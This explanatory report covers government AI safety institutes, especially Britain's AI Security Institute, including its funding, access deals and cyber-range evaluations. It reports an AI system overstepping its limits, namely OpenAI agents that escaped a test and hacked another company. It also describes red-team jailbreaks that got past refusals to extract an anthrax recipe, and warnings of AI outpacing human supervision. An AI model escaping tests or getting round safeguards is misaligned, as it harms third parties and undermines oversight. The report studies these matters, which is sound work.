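# Government AI safety institutes: building technical capacity and coordinating between countries

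## What government AI safety institutes are and how they began

A government AI safety institute is a public body, or a body with a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced AI systems for safety or security. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, within a day of each other. A year later, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such bodies. Their official names differ, and some have changed. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the European Union, a regulator called the AI Office does this work alongside its other duties. A body's functions are therefore a better guide than its name to whether it counts as a safety institute.

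AI safety institutes test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date), research how AI systems fail and how to measure those failures, write guidance for developers and other testers, advise their own governments, and work with their counterparts abroad. The balance varies between institutes, but testing is central. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all the other work of the British, American and Japanese institutes was connected to testing in some way, although at that date only the British institute had published much about tests it had run. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use its partners' methods.

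In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave several reasons for testing advanced AI models itself. Most tests took place inside the companies that made the models, outsiders could not verify the results, and developers followed no common standard. Some tests also require secret knowledge. For example, to judge a model's advice on a weapon, the tester has to know what good advice looks like. An independent laboratory could address the first three problems, but probably not the need for secret knowledge.

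### Regulators, standards bodies and private evaluators

Most institutes, unlike regulators, cannot order a company to do something or punish it for refusing. The UK government wrote that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The exception is the EU AI Office, which can request information from developers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act, according to Variengien and Martinet's *AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Partly for that reason, the think tank Centre for Future Generations argued in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) that the Office is not really an AI safety institute. It still qualifies by function, since evaluating general-purpose models is part of its job and it has participated alongside the other institutes from the start.

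In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS compared the institutes to the American agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. The comparison fits the testing but not the ratings, at least for the British institute, which set out to describe what a system can do and let others judge it.

A standards body brings companies, experts and officials together to agree on written specifications, and AI safety institutes supply it with methods and evidence. The two are hard to separate in the United States, where the institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Araujo and colleagues reported the complaint that institutes duplicate the work of standards bodies.

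Private evaluators, including the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, were testing models before any institute existed. They have the skills to do this but lack a government's access to secret information and its standing with other governments. Britain planned for its institute to complement them. Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reported from an expert workshop in Oxford, in *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, that institutes could also coordinate outside testers.

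### What a test looks like

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The UK government has said that it is not an exam with a pass mark. The example below shows the steps, and it is invented, including the numbers. The steps follow the order in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which summarises the advice of the institutes' network.

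Suppose a developer gives an institute pre-deployment access to a new model, which lets staff use it three weeks before the public can. Staff first decide to test whether the model, working alone, can break into a poorly defended office network. A break-in takes several steps, so they run the model as an agent. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an agent as a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools, with relatively little human intervention. Staff build twenty simulated networks and hide a code word in each, where only an intruder should be able to read it. Then they connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it tasks and tools, runs the test and records what happens.

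The model retrieves four code words in the first round. Staff see in the logs that it often stopped after one failed command, so they rewrite the instructions, add a note-taking tool and allow more steps. In the second round it retrieves eleven. This effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and without it the institute would have reported four. A tester who wanted to know how the model performs for ordinary users would tune it less. Staff then read the transcripts and find that in two of the eleven cases a set-up error had left the code word in an open folder. They drop those two networks and report nine successes out of the remaining eighteen, along with the settings, the number of repeated runs and the margin of error.

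After measuring the model's ability, staff would test its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests. They would pose as criminals and try to talk or trick the model into helping them. A government needs both tests because a model's ability doesn't show how strong its safeguards are.

### Five parts of state capacity

Setting up an AI safety institute is easier than equipping it to test AI. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August 2026, and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation. Its researchers warned against reading the sample as a ranking. The gap is consistent with what the Centre for Future Generations had argued two years earlier, that setting up an institute means building state capacity, meaning a government's ability to do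 a task itself or to check those who do it. For testing AI, that ability depends on staff, money, tools, computing power, access to models, and authority.

Staff are scarce because governments compete for them with companies that pay far more. Britain opened an office in San Francisco to be near the people it wanted to hire. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported that the British institute had dozens of researchers and the American one had around a dozen staff in all.

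How long an institute's funding lasts matters as well as how large it is. The UK government invested an initial £100 million in the taskforce that became its institute, and promised to hold annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need. The American institute had $10 million for 2024–25, and Congress could revise its funding every year. Canada allotted C$50 million over five years, which the Centre for Future Generations noted was modest but predictable.

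Britain released its testing framework, Inspect, as open-source software, so a small institute doesn't have to write its own. Computing power is harder to share than software. The British institute received priority access to a national pool that was to include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, and a 2024 partnership between Britain and Canada also covered shared computing resources.

A tester using a developer's ordinary interface sees the finished model's answers. Testers can learn more by using a version from before the final stages of training or by examining the model's internal workings. Variengien and Martinet warned that voluntary access through an interface might not be enough for a thorough test.

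Authority is the legal power to demand access, information or changes. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the British institute has no authority to make companies share their models, relies on their goodwill, and has seen its access to unreleased models come under threat. Araujo and colleagues argued that lacking this authority let the first institutes move quickly, because it spared them procedure and political fights. They also thought companies had probably cooperated partly because they expected stricter rules if they refused. If so, companies might cooperate less as stricter rules became less likely.

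An institute that lacks skilled staff, early access to AI systems or legal powers may be unable to make good use of the others. Without early access, even excellent staff can test only what the public already uses. An institute with full legal powers but no engineers can demand documents that nobody there can check.

### From two institutes to a network of ten

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. On 2 November 2023, the second day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which it called the world's first in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). The United States had announced its own institute the day before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced establishment of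 the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)*. But Britain already had a working team, while the US Department of Commerce had yet to set up the institute it described in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). The department wanted the American institute to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, provide researchers with places to run tests, and work with similar institutes abroad, including Britain's.

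Japan followed in February 2024. By the second summit, in Seoul, there were enough such bodies for governments to consider linking them. On 21 May 2024 Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. They agreed to seek methods that complement one another and work together, and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They said the steps they would take "may include" exchanging information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations jointly. CSIS observed that the statement left both the goals and the mechanisms undefined.

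CSIS reported that in September 2024 the American secretaries of commerce and state confirmed Kenya as the final member, at that stage, of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and that Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, were not on the list. The Network opened in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It had the same ten members in July 2026.

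In the founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), members plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results. They also plan to work towards common best practices for testing, possibly through joint exercises, and to promote shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results. Finally, they plan to include countries at all levels of development by sharing information and tools in accessible form. Each commitment is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the statement contains no budget, deadline or voting rule, so no member could be held to it. The loose wording allowed a regulator with legal powers to sign the same statement as institutes without them. Members later tested models together, including on how well models follow safety rules in different languages,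 as the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) describes the change as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasizes the removal of "safety" from the name. The "re-focus" could mean that the members gave something up, or that they settled on the part of the work they could do together.

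There is evidence that the purpose narrowed. In 2024 the members described themselves as bodies that advance AI safety and help to minimise harm. The British announcement of the new name uses "safety" only as part of the old name and never uses "risk". It is about trust, adoption, jobs and growth for businesses. The American government also took "safety" out of its own institute's name, and in May 2026 NIST did the same to the industry consortium attached to it. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the consortium's renaming as part of a continuing shift under President Trump.

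The more favourable reading is that the new name reflects what the members have managed to agree on. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) lists eight points of consensus from the San Diego talks and the members' other work. Nearly all concern method, such as stating the objective before the test, reporting enough for others to repeat it, checking the transcripts and giving the uncertainty. Governments can accept all of these even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is or whether to regulate it. Testing was also among the four founding areas, so the new name describes work the members had already taken on. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, counted the renamed Network among the most tangible policy innovations of the AI summits, though she was praising the institutes' work,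 not the new name.

On balance, the stated purpose seems to have shrunk more than the work has. In July 2026 the Canadian institute was still arguing over which details of chemical, biological and nuclear test data to withhold, which suggests it was still looking for dangerous abilities. However, after San Diego the members left open whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. A test without one may still be good measurement, but a minister would have to guess what the score means for public safety. By July 2026 the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had each taken up one of the five open questions the members listed, but none had chosen the question about risk models.

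## The British institute, a research body inside a ministry

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. The New York Times traced the British institute to that meeting, where Sunak recalled the three men saying that AI was developing at a pace that surprised even them. By mid-2026 the institute had about a hundred staff and had tested some of the most powerful American models before their release, although it still had no legal right to access any of them.

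### From the science ministry to the Cabinet Office

The task force had been building its team for about four months when the UK government made it a permanent institute in November 2023. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the task force, stayed on as chair, and its advisory board of security and computing experts also remained. The government gave the institute a wide remit, from bias and misinformation to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI.

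The institute sat within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government had set up in the same year. The government probably had practical reasons for not choosing a regulator or an intelligence agency. New legal powers would have required legislation, and the task force was already at work. An intelligence agency knows a lot about weapons and cyberattacks, but it can't easily publish research or recruit abroad. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who came from Harvard, heads the institute's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle gave another reason, saying that the work was rooted in partnerships with the leading AI companies and that the staff were scientists, not politicians. A company may well show an unreleased model more readily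 to scientists than to officials who could fine it.

In the same speech, Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's scientists.

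Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Hogarth said in a statement in Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* that its focus had been on security from the start. But the 2023 remit had named bias and misinformation, so the institute officially lost part of its original task. It continued to work on human control of AI. In a 2025 letter to Parliament, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

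The institute has also moved closer to the prime minister. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became Keir Starmer's AI adviser while keeping her post, dividing her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, abolished the science ministry. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. A new AI Taskforce became responsible for the institute under the former science minister Patrick Vallance, who reports directly to Burnham, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). By the end of November, the institute had not updated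 its website to reflect these changes.

### Recruiting against the AI companies

The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, which presumably excludes some administrators and policy officials. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in mid-2026, but it may have rounded down or counted only technical staff. By either figure, the institute has grown since October 2024, when Araujo and colleagues put the number of its researchers in the dozens.

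The staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in mid-2026, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The mix suits the work because judging whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon takes different knowledge from getting the model to give that advice.

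British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition and are paid on fixed grades. The institute describes its structure as unique within government and says it can operate like a start-up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government for less than the private sector pays. As evidence, they cite the Civil Service Commission, which oversees official recruitment, on the urgent hiring of specialists for a government priority.

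Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for a civil servant, but The New York Times reported that many had turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, and that some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, also gave up potential gains by selling his shares after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. The company was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could be worth $900 billion in 2026.

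Staff who come for a tour of duty eventually leave, so the institute has to keep recruiting just to stay the same size. Its leadership has also changed, and two new directors had replaced Beaumont by November 2026. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The institute is at greater risk of this than most public bodies because many of its staff could earn several times as much elsewhere.

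### Budget totals and annual spending

The government's initial £100 million for the task force was an investment, not a yearly budget. The same is probably true of the £360 million of government money that The New York Times reported in 2026, since the newspaper gave no period for it. The newspaper compared this sum with the roughly $10 million that the American institute was to receive that year, which makes the gap look larger than it is. If the £360 million had to last from 2023 to 2030, it would come to about £51 million a year, or nearly $70 million, which is still about seven times the American figure. In September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* called the institute the best-funded in the world, which is true at least in comparison with the American institute.

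According to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, from 1 December 2026, the Budget added £500 million for AI testing and security to the £200 million from the previous Spending Review. The £500 million also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say what share the institute would get, so the full sum can't be counted as part of its budget.

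### What the institute and the companies exchange

The institute gets access to models through voluntary arrangements with their developers. It says it has priority access to leading models, and it has signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. The agreement that Britain announced with Anthropic in February 2025 came from a separate body, the Sovereign AI unit, and was mainly about using AI to help the economy rather than testing models.

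In return for access, a company gets skilled attackers to test its model at public expense and a chance to fix the weaknesses they find. In a demonstration for The New York Times, Davies's team asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The team also broke through the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. After a test, the institute tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The company presumably also gains some credibility with the public and with ministers, who can say that an outsider has checked the model.

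The institute publishes some of its findings but shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It has good reason to do so, since a full account of how the team obtained an anthrax recipe would help other people obtain one. But outsiders can't check how serious the private findings were or whether the companies fixed the problems. Even the institute's researchers receive no information from the companies about how the top models are trained and created.

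The institute cannot penalise a company that declines to give it access to a model. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in early September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report in Parliament, and Burnham answered in general terms about the risks and benefits of AI. The Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Later that month, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined again and that OpenAI might hold back a model too. This time the White House had asked both companies to wait for American reviews, and 17 days passed before Britain regained access.

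### What the institute has delivered

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science ministry's annual report for 2025–26, write that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Companies can repair weaknesses found at that stage before any criminal has the model. The count doesn't show how dangerous the weaknesses were or how many the companies repaired, and it comes from the ministry that ran the institute. However, the New York Times similarly reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

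The institute can also turn a test into advice quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it kept from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in software. The institute released its findings on the model six days later. On 15 April the science secretary and the security minister used them in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Jarvis, 2026), which warned that AI was changing the threat from cyberattacks. The law firm Wiggin quoted the central finding, that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Anthropic had said much the same about its own product, but the test let ministers rely on a government body's judgement instead of repeating a company's claim.

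Much of the AI Security Institute's public research does not depend on early access. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of model testing for general readers. A large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions appeared in the journal *Science*. In June 2026 the institute released a benchmark, in five languages, that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. It has also compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of the leading closed models. The open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This gap affects the value of early access, because a dangerous ability that the institute finds in a closed model may be freely available within months.

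### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's most prominent advice so far is a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, which the AI Security Institute (2026) published on 30 November at his request. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), discussed AI companies using their own models to build the next ones. They stressed their uncertainty, but believed that if nothing changed, AI might advance beyond people's ability to supervise it, and that serious harm could follow. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

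According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, de Zoete and Burnikell began their argument with figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on how much AI research AI already does. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI the average researcher was directing AI agents through the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If this continues, a system might design a more powerful system, which designs the next. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could greatly speed up changes that used to take years. The directors thought AI-driven research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

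The directors thought the danger could arise without full automation. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give some of the checking to other AI systems, and an undetected error could affect the next generation of models. Governments might also find out late, because companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, relaying a report by Politico, added that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had begun. The directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

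Some of these claims have better evidence than others. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the institute's own measurements had shown the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months. Those results show fast progress in one field. On the automation of AI research, the letter relied heavily on what the companies chose to share. OpenAI's figure measures how much its researchers use agents, not how much good research results. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model, so the step from 26% to self-improvement without people is a forecast.

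De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged most of this. They wrote that many of the statistics were the developers' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power and training data, or AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, could slow progress. The letter is best read as a warning from well-placed people who don't have all the data they need. It still affected policy. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would seek an international agreement on human control of AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The institute promised drafts of voluntary standards for monitoring frontier models, managing risk and disclosing how far companies have automated their research.

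### Goodwill or legal powers

Critics say that an institute without legal powers depends on the companies it tests. The companies choose which models it sees, when it sees them and what it learns about how they were made. The institute might also hesitate to embarrass a company whose next model it hopes to test. Nothing in the published record shows that this has happened, and the six-hour break into ChatGPT was unflattering to OpenAI. But an outsider would find it hard to tell, because so much of the research is private.

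Defenders reply that voluntary status has won the institute early access to models and good staff. Their best evidence is that Britain's was the only government institute outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. The EU AI Office, which has legal powers, did not receive it. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This doesn't prove that voluntary status was the cause, since Anthropic might have valued Britain's unusually strong team or its close ties to American security agencies. The argument about staff is weaker still. People took a pay cut to do important work with a technical team, and a law requiring companies to share their models would not obviously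 put them off.

The events of September 2026 damaged the defenders' case, because goodwill failed just as new models arrived. The letter of 29 November suggests another weakness, though the directors did not spell it out. If companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, a test shortly before release comes late even when everybody cooperates. Finding out what happens inside the companies would require regular information about unreleased models. A company has less reason to volunteer this information than to accept free help with a product it is about to sell.

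Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year later the government had yet to introduce a bill. The article called for a law against developing superintelligence, or AI smarter than humans, and for the institute to become the regulator that enforces it.

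The pressure grew in autumn 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

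On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the US Congress require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside AI companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that small companies, unlike large ones, could not absorb the cost of such rules. A British law that covered only the handful of companies referred to in Labour's manifesto would largely avoid that problem, but it would miss small models that anyone can download and alter.

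A law could separate the power to demand access to a model from the power to decide its release, which the British debate often conflates. Parliament could require companies to give the institute access and information while leaving release decisions with the company or another body. The institute could then begin a test without relying on a company's goodwill, and it could remain a research body. Making it the regulator, as the LabourList article proposed, would give it more control, but company engineers might be less candid with people who could block their product. Under either law, a company could still keep a model out of Britain, and a British statute can't overrule a White House request to an American company.

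Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest reducing the dependence in a different way, by having the institute do more work that does not rely on early access. In particular, they want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for paying customers. The institute would help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them. They argue that no other public body is better placed than the institute to do this. The industry already adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy, and the government has estimated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right policies.

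The proposal would make the institute useful even when no company is willing to share a model, but it has drawbacks. It goes beyond the institute's remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen that remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the technical staff. Certified firms would not replace early access either, since checking a hospital's AI system reveals little about the next frontier model.

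They also want the institute to work with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research, on ways to verify what AI companies and AI agents do. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep both posts, which Onwurah called a clear conflict of interest. Hogarth had dealt with a similar conflict by selling his shares. Legal powers would not remove such conflicts, because Britain draws its AI advisers from the same small group of people as the companies do.

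At the start of December 2026 the government was still relying on the companies' consent. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The bill he promised to pass would put new duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers to protect them from cyberattacks.

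## What a test of a frontier model requires

After a company agrees to let an institute test its model, the institute still needs people, software, computing power and a secure place to run the test. The cyber evaluations that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in 2026 show what each is for. AISI published the results and many of its methods, and described a serious failure in its own testing.

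### Choosing the question and obtaining the model

A cyber evaluation might measure whether a model can attack a network by itself, how much it helps a human attacker, or how often it attacks something it wasn't instructed to attack. Each needs a different test. AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, mainly measure whether a model that already has a foothold in a company's network can take over the rest without human help.

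Choosing which question a test should answer requires people who know how real attacks happen, but almost no computing power. Some of these people need security clearance to use the government's classified information about threats. They also have to choose which models to test. In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

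Testers next need access to the model. AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed in October 2026 that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements with developers (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). The version sold to the public comes with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. If a filter stops the model at the third step of an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have managed the fourth, so developers let AISI switch off the cyber classifiers.

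A company gives the testers a more dangerous model than the one it sells. The institute needs engineers to connect the model to its own systems, software to record every request and its cost, and strict control over which staff can use the model. It can download an open model without asking anyone, but then it needs enough computing power to run it.

### Building a network to attack

AISI's simpler cyber tests are "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. But each task tests only one skill, while a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines.

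To measure that, AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to full control of its network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes the network as about 20 machines in four sections. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither range has defenders or penalties for setting off alarms. AISI warned in April 2026 that ranges like these would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

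Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has separate corporate, management and research parts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. The builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model's goal was to gain administrator control of the research part.

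The work took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two had. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An institute therefore needs a permanent team of network engineers and professional attackers, because it may have to start building the next range as soon as it finishes the last.

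Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave both models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though they still had no login details. The result is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a fairly well-protected network from the inside, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

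The simulation was also easier than many real networks in some respects, because nobody was watching for intruders and AISI had switched off some Windows protections that didn't work well with its virtual machines. It had no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment either, which made it different but not necessarily easier.

### Estimating how long a person would take

Knowing that a model completed 22 of 32 steps is of little use to a minister, so AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the same task. For The Last Ones, the estimate is about 20 hours. Making these estimates requires experienced security professionals, who either do the task or judge how long it would take.

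AISI uses many such estimates to calculate a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. If AISI overestimated the time for every task by the same factor, the time horizon would be too long, but its doubling time would still be right. If it overestimated only the long tasks, progress would look faster than it was.

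A test also stops giving a reliable measure once models pass nearly all of its tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (May 2026) reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite, even under a tight limit on computing. Without that limit, AISI could no longer have calculated a reliable time horizon. Longer tasks would solve this, but calibrating them takes more expert time. Timing one expert on a 20-hour task takes half a working week, and timing several experts on a task that lasts months would hardly be practical.

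### Bringing out the model's full ability

Elicitation requires engineers who know how to instruct a model and which tools to give it, as well as a lot of computing power. AISI sets the computing budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed 2.5 million tokens for the easier capture-the-flag tasks, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for each attempt on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million token limit.

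The token budget can decide the result. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy, so with a limit of 2.5 million AISI would almost certainly have recorded a failure. An institute that can't afford long runs will tend to underestimate how dangerous models are. But the sums are not enormous. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. At the median price, all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs would have cost about $2,000, which is surely far less than five months of work by the people who built the range.

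AISI said that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results, and it treats them as a minimum. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may matter more to a government worried about criminals than what the models can do alone.

### What ten attempts can show

A model given the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, so testers repeat the run. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the model had become twice as good within weeks.

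A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the centre is 0.356 and the margin 0.248, so the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 60%. For 6 successes, the centre is 0.572 and the margin 0.260, so the plausible range is 31% to 83%. The table applies the same calculation to AISI's other results.

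| Range | Model | Completed attempts | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (May, later version) | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (May, later version) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

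Overlapping intervals don't prove that two versions are equal, so a direct comparison is useful. The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in nine of 20 attempts combined. Given that total, Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a gap at least as large as the one AISI saw if the versions were equally good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each version.

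The later version was probably better, but the evidence comes partly from another test, Cooling Tower, which it solved and the April version could not, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Counting steps also helps, because a simple count of completions treats a run that stops at step 30 the same as one that stops at step 5, though the first is much more impressive. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

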